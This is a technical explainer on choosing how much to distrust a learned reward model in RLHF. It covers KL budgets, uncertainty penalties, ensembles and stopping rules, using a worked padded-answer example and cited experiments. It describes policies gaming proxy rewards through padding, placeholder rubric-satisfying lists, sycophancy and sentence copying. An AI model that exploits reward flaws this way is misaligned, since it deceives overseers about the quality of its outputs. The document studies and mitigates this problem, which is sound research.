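# How to calibrate the amount of distrust placed in a learned reward model

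## Learned reward models and the settings that express distrust in them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for adjusting a language model to do what people want. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a second model, called the reward model or proxy, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This score stands in for the true reward, which is what the people concerned would prefer on average and which nobody observes directly.

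A learned reward model is wrong in places, and optimisation raises the probability of whatever scores high, including answers that score high by mistake. RLHF systems therefore normally contain at least one setting that limits how far training relies on the reward model. Such a setting can be called a distrust budget, and the calibration problem is how to choose its value.

### From comparisons to a score

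*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists four stages in the standard pipeline: supervised fine-tuning, preference data generation, reward modelling and RL fine-tuning. Developers first train a pretrained model on good example answers. They keep a frozen copy of the result as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A policy is the language model viewed as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. Annotators then mark the better of two responses to the same prompt.

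To turn these marks into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting the reward model is a logistic regression on score differences. It chooses $\hat r$ to minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(\hat r(x,y^+)-\hat r(x,y^-))$, where $y^+$ is the response the annotator preferred and $y^-$ is the other one.

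The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score on one prompt leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged, as Zhao proves in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). A developer therefore can't tell from a score of 4 whether a response is good in absolute terms, and the scores have no natural zero below which the developer could decide to stop trusting the reward model.

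### Training against the score

The last stage changes the policy so as to maximise

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

averaged over prompts. The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of that movement.

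This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) takes one line of algebra. For any policy $\pi$, the objective equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_\beta)+\beta\log Z$. The last term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL term reaches its minimum of zero only at $\pi=\pi_\beta$. Real training only approximates this optimum, since nobody can enumerate all possible responses. (Notation varies: Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write $\beta$ for the inverse of this coefficient, so that a large $\beta$ there means more trust.) Direct preference optimisation, a popular variant that skips the separate reward model, rests on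 the same formula solved for $\hat r$, and it keeps $\beta$. Dropping the reward model does not get rid of the number.

To see the effect of $\beta$, suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy gives a brief answer with probability 0.69, a thorough answer with probability 0.30, and a padded answer, long and full of headings but useless, with probability 0.01. The proxy rewards are 1, 2 and 4. The true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, so the proxy is exactly right on 99% of what the reference policy writes. At $\beta=1$ the formula multiplies the reference probabilities by $e$, $e^2$ and $e^4$, which gives 1.88, 2.22 and 0.55. Dividing these by their sum, 4.64, gives the new policy.

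| Policy | Brief | Thorough | Padded | KL | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.690 | 0.300 | 0.010 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.29 |
| β = 2 | 0.561 | 0.402 | 0.036 | 0.05 | 1.51 | 1.37 |
| β = 1.5 | 0.512 | 0.433 | 0.055 | 0.10 | 1.60 | 1.38 |
| β = 1 | 0.404 | 0.478 | 0.118 | 0.30 | 1.83 | 1.36 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.099 | 0.319 | 0.581 | 2.19 | 3.06 | 0.74 |

As $\beta$ falls, the proxy reward rises throughout. The true reward also rises at first, as probability moves from the brief answer to the thorough one, and peaks near $\beta=1.33$. Below that, the padded answer gains probability fast enough to lower the true reward. At $\beta=0.5$, more than half of all responses are padded, and the trained policy is much worse than the untrained one. Overoptimisation is this stretch where the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls, and it can't be detected from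 the proxy column alone.

The derivative of expected true reward with respect to $1/\beta$ equals the covariance of true and proxy reward under the current policy, so expected true reward starts to fall as $1/\beta$ increases once that covariance turns negative. In the example, the covariance is 0.17 at the reference policy and −0.17 at $\beta=1$. A developer who checked the reward model only on the reference policy's answers would have correctly found it sound on those answers, but would have missed the negative covariance at $\beta=1$.

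Some reward model errors do not lead to overoptimisation, although Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls it "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF, which may be a fair description of common experience. If the reward model scored the padded answer at 1.5 instead of 4, it would still overrate it badly, but the true reward would climb toward 2 as $\beta$ fell. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error that adds the same constant to every response's reward does no harm, and that the damage depends on how the error relates to the behaviour that optimisation favours. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) identifies the dangerous case as a bad output whose proxy reward exceeds that of the truly best output, as the padded answer's does at 4. The same paper adds that a middling score such as 1.5 can still slow training, because a policy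 that improves by small gradient steps may stall near the bad output, an effect the exact formula does not capture.

### The curve in a 2026 training run

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall for learned reward models in 2023. It also appears in a newer style of training, in which a language model judge grades each response against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The reward is the weighted share of criteria the response satisfies, and it serves as the proxy in place of a Bradley-Terry model.

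*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on medical prompts whose rubrics average about 30 criteria. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward. Every 20 steps, the policy also answered HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 medical prompts with rubrics written by physicians, and both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs twenty times as much to run, served as the gold evaluator, the experiment's stand-in for true reward.

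Both scores rose until around step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall while the proxy score kept climbing to 72%. The gap widened from 29 points to as many as 44. The prompts came from outside the training set, so the policy had not memorised them. It had learned to raise the proxy score in ways that carried over to new prompts, which is how Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting.

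The gold score's decline could come from the gold judge if its errors change as the policy's style changes, and Yang and colleagues concede that the divergence alone does not rule this out. A judge that was merely stricter would lower the whole curve by a constant, which would not explain the decline. The late answers favour the simpler explanation that the answers got worse, since they consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfy criteria about structure and add little content. Nearly every configuration was run only once, but this is a less serious weakness because the pattern recurred on science prompts, where the gold score fell by more than 21 points from its peak, and in models of 4 and 1.7 billion parameters.

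Yang and colleagues propose dropping a random part of each rubric at every step, so that no single criterion reliably adds to the reward. Dropping about half raised the medical gold score, averaged over steps 400 to 600, from 28.2% to 30.1%, but hardly changed the peak (31.5% against 31.2%). Stopping the ordinary run at step 240 would have given about as high a score, but identifying that step requires the gold evaluator's scores.

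### Four places to put distrust

The KL coefficient acts on the policy. It penalises movement away from the reference policy in any direction, so in the example it holds back the thorough answer as well as the padded one. Some work replaces the penalty with a hard limit, maximising proxy reward subject to a KL divergence of at most $K$. For a single prompt, the two forms give the same set of policies. In the table, a limit of 0.10 and a coefficient of 1.5 select the same row.

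An uncertainty coefficient, $\lambda$, lowers the score of responses the reward model is unsure about. Training uses $\hat r(x,y)-\lambda u(x,y)$, where $u$ estimates the reward model's uncertainty about each response, often from disagreement among an ensemble of reward models. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a method of this kind, which weakens updates in regions where the proxy and the true reward are likely to differ widely. If $u$ were 1 for the padded answer and 0 for the others, $\lambda=4$ would completely fix the example. No value of $\lambda$ would change the scores if the reward model were confidently wrong, with $u$ at 0 for every answer.

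The radius, $\delta$, sets the size of the ambiguity set, which is the set of reward functions that training treats as plausible. Developers draw this set around the proxy and look for the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across it. At $\delta=0$ the set contains only the proxy, which amounts to full trust. To protect against the padded answer, the set must be wide enough to include a reward function that scores that answer about as low as people would.

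A stopping point limits how much developers optimise against the reward model, and does not act on the policy, the score or the set. It may be the step at which they halt training. In best-of-n sampling, where the language model writes $n$ candidates and the reward model picks one, the stopping point is $n$. Developers often combine these settings, since a run with a KL coefficient also needs a stopping point.

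### Errors that more comparisons cure, and errors they do not

How large any of these numbers should be depends on why the reward model is wrong. One reason is that annotators labelled only so many pairs. This sampling error shrinks as comparisons accumulate, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out what that implies for the budget. In their model each response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL limit of $K$, the gain in true reward over the reference policy is at most

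$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

One term in the minimum holds because a policy that may move only $K$ away from one that ignores rewards can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, however good its information. The other holds because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, so even a policy free to move anywhere can do no better than pick the best of that many random draws. The practical advice is to let $K$ grow like $\log(pM)$, because a smaller limit misses possible gains and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

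The formula fits their experiments well. A reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and smaller models trained on those labels served as proxies. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best attainable gold reward, against 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A curve in $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the slow growth is more certain than the square root. Over that five-hundredfold increase in data, $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by about 40%. The experiments are limited, however, because the same model supplied both the labels and the gold scores, so the annotator could not be biased relative to the truth.

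Adding comparisons also reduces sampling error unevenly. If annotators compare pairs drawn from the reference policy, the padded answer, at one response in a hundred, would appear only about 20 times in 1,000 comparisons on the example prompt, and real exploits can be far rarer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes strong optimisation as pushing the policy into such thinly covered regions. More comparisons reduce the error in those regions only if they include responses from them.

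Collecting more comparisons does not remove systematic error, such as a bias that annotators may share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues analyzed existing preference data and found that people are more likely to prefer responses matching a user's views. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace how training magnifies such a bias. Whether the policy drifts toward agreeing with users depends on the covariance between agreement and learned reward under the starting policy, the same kind of quantity that located the turn in the example. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes such a reward as $\alpha q+(1-\alpha)s$, where $q$ is the true acceptability of a response and $s$ is a spurious feature that annotators happen to reward. With more data of the same kind, the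 mixture can be estimated more precisely, but it still includes $s$.

The problem remains even with unbiased annotators, because a comparison records which response someone prefers but not by how much. Suppose 60% of people find answer A better by 1 unit, 40% find answer B better by 5, and everyone votes accordingly. With unlimited data, Bradley-Terry training gives A a reward $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$ higher than B's, although B is better on average by 1.4. Halpern and colleagues show that pairwise choices cannot reliably identify the response with the highest average reward, except in the special case where choice probabilities are linear in reward differences. They also describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that a reward model linear in fixed features can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees on the right one and the data are complete, because the same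 few parameters must also fit all the other comparisons. The proof establishes that such cases exist but gives no estimate of how common they are.

The padded answer's score of 4 could come from either source, and the table would look the same in both cases. If annotators rarely saw padded answers, a few hundred well-chosen comparisons would correct the score and the budget could loosen. But if they saw plenty and liked the headings, further comparisons would reinforce the mistake, so having more data would not justify a looser budget. Positions on calibration differ over which evidence should set the number: the quantity of preference data, the distance the policy has moved, the reward model's uncertainty estimates, its errors on held-out comparisons, or new judgements from outside the model.

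## Setting distrust by how far the policy may move

Distance from the reference policy was the first kind of evidence used to set distrust in the reward model for language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied RLHF to GPT-2 and subtracted a KL penalty from the reward, partly to keep the policy where the reward model was valid.

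There is a strong case for setting distrust by how far the policy may move from the reference policy. Annotators usually compare responses sampled from the reference policy or its close relatives, so there is some reason to trust the reward model on responses like those. As the policy moves away, more of its responses are of kinds that no annotator has judged. Measuring the KL divergence between the two policies takes little extra compute, since it needs only their log-probabilities on responses already sampled for training. A KL penalty also doesn't require a list of the reward model's faults. It restrains padding, flattery and invented citations whether or not anyone has noticed that the reward model overrates them.

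Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, turn this argument into a bound. The average error of the reward model on the new policy's responses is at most $C$ times its root-mean-square error on the responses it learned from. If the prompts stay the same,

$$C=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))^2\big]}$$

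which is 1 for a policy that has not moved and grows with distance. In the padded-answer example, the reward model errs by 4 on one reference answer in a hundred, for a root-mean-square error of 0.4. At $\beta=1$, $C$ is 1.54, so the bound allows an average overestimate of 0.62, and the actual one is 0.47. At $\beta=0.5$, $C$ is 5.84, and the actual overestimate of 2.33 almost reaches the bound of 2.34. Distance has multiplied a small error nearly sixfold.

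The bound can't say where to stop, because the root-mean-square error in it is measured against the true reward, which preference labels do not reveal. ($C$ also depends on the chi-squared divergence, which reacts to large probability ratios more sharply than KL does.)

### A coefficient and a limit are two forms of one problem

The equivalence between a penalty $\beta$ and a hard limit $K$ has a short proof. Let $K$ be the KL divergence of the penalised optimum $\pi_\beta$. Since $\pi_\beta$ is optimal, any other policy $\pi$ satisfies

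$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[\hat r]-\beta\,\big(K-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

If $\pi$ stays within the limit $K$, the bracket is not negative, so the proxy reward of $\pi$ is no higher than that of $\pi_\beta$. Therefore $\pi_\beta$ also solves the problem with limit $K$. Conversely, the KL divergence of $\pi_\beta$ rises continuously from zero as $\beta$ falls, so every limit that binds has a matching coefficient.

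The coefficient $\beta$ is the extra proxy reward that one more nat of KL would add, where a nat is the unit of KL when the logarithm is natural. In the earlier table, lowering $\beta$ from 2 to 1.5 raised KL by 0.05 and proxy reward by 0.09, or about 1.8 per nat.

The penalty coefficient $\beta$ and the KL limit still differ in use. Doubling every reward score has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a coefficient of 0.05 is hard to interpret without knowing how widely the scores spread. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to variance 1 on reference responses, which keeps coefficients comparable. A limit in nats does not depend on the scale of the scores. A single $\beta$ corresponds to a limit on KL averaged over prompts, which lets the policy move furthest on prompts where scores vary most. Setting a separate limit for each prompt would require a separate $\beta$ for each.

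### Ways of choosing the number

The simplest method is a sweep, which means training once at each of several KL coefficients and comparing the results. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) did this in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* with 1-billion-parameter policies on summarisation and dialogue, and each run took about five hours on four A100 GPUs. In theory, proxy reward should rise steadily with KL across such a sweep, but theirs rose and fell, which they attributed to training noise. With only one run per coefficient, a lucky run can therefore look like a good setting. The comparison also needs a score from outside the reward model, because choosing by proxy reward alone would favour the setting that constrains the policy least.

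Ziegler and colleagues ran into the same noise. Runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, so for some experiments they fixed the KL and let $\beta$ vary. At each update, their controller computes the relative error, clips it, and adjusts the coefficient:

$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-K}{K},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t)$$

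Suppose the target $K$ is 6 nats, the policy is at 9, and $\beta$ is 0.100. The relative error is 0.5, the clip cuts it to 0.2, and $\beta$ rises to 0.102. No update can change $\beta$ by more than 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates.

An adaptive controller's gradual response can cause trouble. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, a 2023 paper on an alternative to the standard algorithm, reports a run in which the KL coefficient started at 0.05 and the policy drifted far from the reference. The KL term then grew until it dominated the reward, and the reward began to fall midway through training.

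The controller keeps the KL divergence near a target, but the researcher has to choose that target. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 nats when training for vivid description and 10 for positive sentiment. For summaries they used fixed KL coefficients, 0.1 on news articles and 0.03 on Reddit posts. This much variation within one paper and one family of models suggests that a good budget for one task is only a rough guide to another.

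Constrained RLHF, which Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2023, sets a target for the proxy score instead. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with a single learned reward model. Developers first train policies with no KL penalty and compare their proxy and gold scores to find the proxy point, $\theta$, which is the proxy score at which the gold score peaks. They then train a policy to reach $\theta$ while staying as close as possible to the reference policy.

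A multiplier $\mu$ sets the weight on reward in this second stage. The usual update, which *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) sets out for constrained RLHF in general, moves the multiplier according to how badly the policy violates the constraint and never lets it fall below zero:

$$\mu\leftarrow\max\{0,\ \mu+\eta\,(\theta-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r])\}$$

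where $\eta$ is a step size. While the score is below target, reward gains weight, and above target it loses weight. For any fixed positive $\mu$ the best policy is the familiar $\pi_\beta$ with $\beta=1/\mu$, so this method also selects from the same family of policies. In the padded-answer example, $\theta$ would be about 1.65, which corresponds to $\beta\approx1.33$ and a KL of 0.135. The procedure finds the right $\beta$ automatically once it has $\theta$, but finding $\theta$ takes a gold evaluator and at least one run taken past its peak.

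In direct preference optimisation, the loss on each pair of responses is $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$, where $h$ is how much training has raised the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one, compared with the reference policy. If annotators prefer one response 73% of the time, the average loss is lowest when $\beta h=1$ for that response. At $\beta=0.5$, this minimum multiplies the odds of that response over the other by $e^2\approx7$, and at $\beta=0.1$ by $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$.

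Dynamic variants give each pair, or each batch, its own $\beta$, so a developer could use a high value where the label looks doubtful and a low one where it looks clear. The benefit depends on how well the rule recognises doubtful labels. A rule that relied on the model's own confidence would let the policy move far on confident mistakes. When each pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling as $h$ grows, at any positive $\beta$, so how far the policy moves also depends on when training stops.

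### The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted

None of these methods shows how true reward depends on distance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured that relationship on models from the GPT-3 series in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The models are old, but later work, including that of Aouad and colleagues, still follows the study's design.

Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the annotators with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the response it scored higher. They held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold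 model's score throughout.

Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, and measuring gold reward from its starting value, they found

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)$$

with different constants $a$ and $b$ in each case. In both formulas $a$ reflects the early gains and $b$ the rate at which they erode. Gao and colleagues suspect that $b$ comes mostly from the reward model failing on responses unlike its training data. Simple noise would not produce it: if the proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed error, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy but never turn down.

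Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. KL for best-of-n is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so 1,000 candidates correspond to 5.9 nats and 60,000 to 10. The RL formula has an infinite slope at $d=0$, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

Each formula implies a best stopping distance. For RL, the derivative is $a-b\log d-b$, and setting it to zero gives

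$$d^*_{\text{RL}}=e^{a/b-1}$$

with a peak reward of $b\,d^*$. For best-of-n, the derivative is $a-2bd$, so

$$d^*_{\text{best-of-}n}=\frac{a}{2b}$$

with a peak of $a^2/4b$.

These formulas also show how much gain is lost by stopping at the wrong KL. An RL run that stops at half the best KL keeps 95% of the possible gain, and one that continues to twice the best KL keeps 92%. For best-of-n, the figures are 91% and 83%. Overshooting by a factor of two loses more than stopping short by the same factor, so a developer who is unsure where the peak is has some reason to aim below it.

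But $a$ and $b$ describe the gold score, so a developer needs gold scores to fit them. The proxy's own curve can't be used instead, and Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for it. They did find that the constants change smoothly with the size of the reward model, with $a$ nearly fixed under RL, so fits on small reward models, which still require gold scores, can help predict the peak for larger ones.

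Most of these RL runs had no explicit KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the gold score at any given KL did not measurably change. The penalty made training settle earlier, much as stopping the run would have. They warn that this may depend on the training settings. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given KL, as the optimality argument above predicts. A proxy score chosen as a stopping point from runs without a penalty could therefore make RLHF with a penalty stop before the gold score peaks.

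A KL budget in nats also doesn't transfer from one optimiser to another. RL used far more KL than best-of-n for the same progress, and Lambert's *Lecture 9* puts the difference at roughly tenfold. Some changes to a policy add KL without affecting either the learned or the true reward, and some small, well-aimed changes alter behaviour a great deal.

The RL formula seems to hold beyond its original setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to direct preference optimisation and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well, so the data support a rise and fall in $d$ more firmly than they support the logarithm.

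Fresh labels can let the policy move further before its reward peaks. Suppose developers retrain the reward model $k$ times, each round covers a distance $d/k$, and the constants stay the same. Gao and colleagues add up the rounds and get a total reward of $d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k)$. The best total distance is then $k$ times as large, and so is the peak reward. These gains can't grow with $k$ forever, because the formula must fail at very short distances, but they show that the relevant distance is from the responses annotators have judged, not necessarily from the original policy.

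It was less clear in these experiments how the constants depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues' rule, in which the budget $K$ grows like $\log(pM)$ for $M$ comparisons, is meant to fill that gap. The rule does not fix the starting budget, because $p$, the share of responses relevant to a prompt, is a stylised quantity that nobody measures. But it does suggest how much to add to a budget that already works. Taken together, their upper and lower bounds imply that ten times as many comparisons would justify roughly 1.2 to 2.3 more nats. The pattern held when a third of the labels were wrong, and when they replaced best-of-n with an approximation to $\pi_\beta$. However, they too had to look at the gold scores to find the peak for each reward model.

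### Clipping the KL estimate, and current practice

Training estimates KL by averaging $\ell=\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over sampled responses. One response with an extreme ratio can dominate the average, so practitioners often clip $\ell$ to $[-\tau, \tau]$. Tang and colleagues derive a rule for choosing $\tau$.

They bound the gap between the objective as measured and the objective under the true reward by three terms. Sampling error grows in proportion to $1+2\beta\tau$, because a wider range makes the average noisier. The reward-shift error is the product of $C$ and the reward model's own error, and does not involve $\tau$. The clipping error is $\beta$ times the average amount that clipping removes. Raising $\tau$ slightly increases the sampling error at a rate of $2\beta\alpha$ and reduces the clipping error at a rate of $\beta\Pr(|\ell|>\tau)$. The best threshold balances the two:

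$$\Pr(|\ell|>\tau)=2\alpha,\qquad \alpha=\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2nm}}$$

for $n$ prompts, $m$ responses to each, and a probability $\delta$ that the bound fails. With 10,000 prompts, four responses each and $\delta=0.05$, the rule clips the most extreme 4.4% of log-ratios. With 1,000 prompts it clips 14%.

The coefficient $\beta$ cancels out of this balance, so a developer can use the rule to decide how much to clip for a given amount of data, but not to choose $\beta$, which the analysis takes as fixed. Tang and colleagues also describe the rule as a heuristic when the same batch is used to set the threshold and compute the estimate. Clipping also weakens the penalty on the responses that have moved furthest. In the example at $\beta=0.5$, the padded answer has a log-ratio of 4.06, so a threshold of 2 would cut its penalty by about half.

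Current practice is much simpler. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course on post-training that developers have largely replaced adaptive controllers with a small fixed KL coefficient, such as the 0.05 in the open-instruct training code, or with no KL term at all where a program can check the answers. Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 402* sets the coefficient to zero by default, recommends 0.05 as a starting point, and warns that 0.1 or more may slow improvement. It also advises adjusting the settings "based on reward curves". That advice is risky with a learned reward model, because the curve shows the model's own scores, which can rise even when the outputs are not improving.

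### The wrong objective at a shorter distance

The main objection to a KL budget is that it changes how far the policy moves but not the direction. A policy kept close to the reference policy still moves toward whatever the reward model overrates. The covariance that Shapira and colleagues identified determines the direction of drift however weak the optimisation is, so a favoured behaviour becomes more common under any positive budget. In the padded-answer example, even $\beta=10$ raises the share of padded answers from 1% to 1.3%.

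Ziegler and colleagues trained a summarization model with a KL penalty, and it still learned to copy whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of comparisons, respectively. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that labellers were using copying as a quick check on quality. If so, the reward model had accurately learned the labellers' shortcut, and the penalty did not stop the policy from exploiting it.

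Shapira and colleagues address a known bias more directly, by adding a penalty on agreement to the reward. They derive this penalty as the smallest correction that keeps agreement with users' false beliefs from increasing. The policy can still improve in other ways, but someone has to identify the bias first, and a KL budget is meant to cover biases that nobody has identified.

One argument for the KL budget is that it limits the damage, and the summarization results partly support this. The researchers did not want copying, but it kept 26 of 30 summaries accurate on Reddit and 29 of 30 on news, compared with 6 of 30 on each for the untrained model. The budget also provides a mathematical guarantee. If the reference policy gives some kind of response with probability $p$, a policy that gives only that kind must have a KL of at least $\log(1/p)$. A policy that gives it in a smaller share of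 responses can have a lower KL, but each share still has a minimum. A limit of 0.10 nats keeps the padded answer at or below about 8% of responses, however high the reward model scores it.

A hard limit provides this guarantee, but a fixed coefficient does not. At $\beta=1.5$, which matches a limit of 0.10 in the original example, padded answers make up 5.5% of responses. If the reward model scored them at 12 instead of 4, they would make up 92% at the same coefficient. The two forms are equivalent only for a known reward function, and the developer does not know the size of the reward model's worst error. In this respect, the older practice of steering toward a KL target was safer than the fixed coefficients that replaced it.

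The guarantee is also weak at the distances people have used. At Ziegler and colleagues' target of 6 nats, a policy could always give a kind of response that the reference policy gives once in 400 tries, and at 10 nats, once in 22,000. A limit of 0.10 nats is tight enough to protect against the padded answer, but by Aouad and colleagues' bound it also caps the possible gain at 0.45 standard deviations of true reward.

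## Setting distrust by the reward model's own uncertainty

In the padded-answer example, no KL coefficient lifts the true reward above 1.38, because any coefficient that lets the policy give the thorough answer more often also lets it give the padded one more often. A penalty on uncertainty can lower the padded answer's score without lowering the thorough answer's. Suppose the reward model is unsure only about the padded answer, with $u=1$ there and 0 elsewhere. At $\beta=0.5$ and $\lambda=4$, the policy gives the thorough answer 76% of the time and the true reward is 1.76, compared with 0.74 at the same $\beta$ without the penalty. The size of the penalty needn't be exact. At $\lambda=2$, the padded answer still scores 2 points too high, but the true reward is 1.72.

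The penalty can also carry a guarantee. Suppose no response's score is too high by more than $\lambda u$. Then the penalised score never exceeds the true reward $r^*$, and for every policy

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r-\lambda u]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*]$$

A policy whose average penalised score is above the true reward of the reference policy must therefore be an improvement. So $\lambda$ should be at least the largest ratio of overestimate to uncertainty, which is 4 in the example. Finding that ratio takes some evidence about true reward, such as the held-out labels that conformal methods use.

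Most work in this area assumes a looser link between uncertainty and error. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* explicitly assumes that the expected size of the reward error is at most some increasing function of the uncertainty. That function could be well above zero even where the uncertainty is zero, for example when every model in an ensemble makes the same error. In that case, no $\lambda$ would be large enough to cover the error.

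### Three ways to combine an ensemble

Researchers most often estimate $u$ with an ensemble, several reward models trained for the same task. Where the preference data pin down a response's score, the models should agree. Elsewhere, differences in initialisation and data order should pull their scores apart. Given scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ for one response, training can use their mean, their minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance:

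$$\bar R=\frac1k\sum_i R_i,\qquad \min_i R_i,\qquad \bar R-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i(R_i-\bar R)^2$$

The last two are called worst-case optimisation and uncertainty-weighted optimisation. If four models score a response at 1 and a fifth scores it at 4, the mean is 1.6, the minimum is 1, and the variance rule with $\lambda=0.5$ gives 0.88. The mean retains part of the fifth model's error. The minimum overrates a response only if every model does, and it has no coefficient to choose, but a single model that underrates a good response is enough to give that response a low score.

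Taking the minimum also requires the models' scores to share a common zero, which Bradley-Terry training does not ensure. If one model scores every response to a prompt 3 points lower than the others, the minimum will nearly always be that model's score, and the ensemble will act like a single reward model. Subtracting each model's average score across responses to the prompt would remove this problem.

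In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) compared the three rules in an experiment that most later work uses as its baseline. They rebuilt Gao and colleagues' design with open models, using a policy of 1.4 billion parameters, proxy reward models of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters. The gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the data, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate how often human annotators disagree. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on identical data with different random seeds.

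The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 candidates, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. The mean, the minimum and the variance rule all raised the final gold score over the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean still led to overoptimisation, while the other two rules did not.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, for which Coste and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm for RLHF at the time. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss in gold score. With a single reward model and noisy labels, preventing overoptimisation took a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the gold score. Most of that larger KL penalty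 was apparently preventing overoptimisation that a more selective penalty could prevent with less loss in gold score.

The disagreement among the models fits this account. In the noisy PPO runs, training on the ensemble's mean reward moved the policy into responses on which the models disagreed, and the variance within the ensemble grew about 2.5-fold. The variance grew by only about 20% under the variance rule with $\lambda=0.1$.

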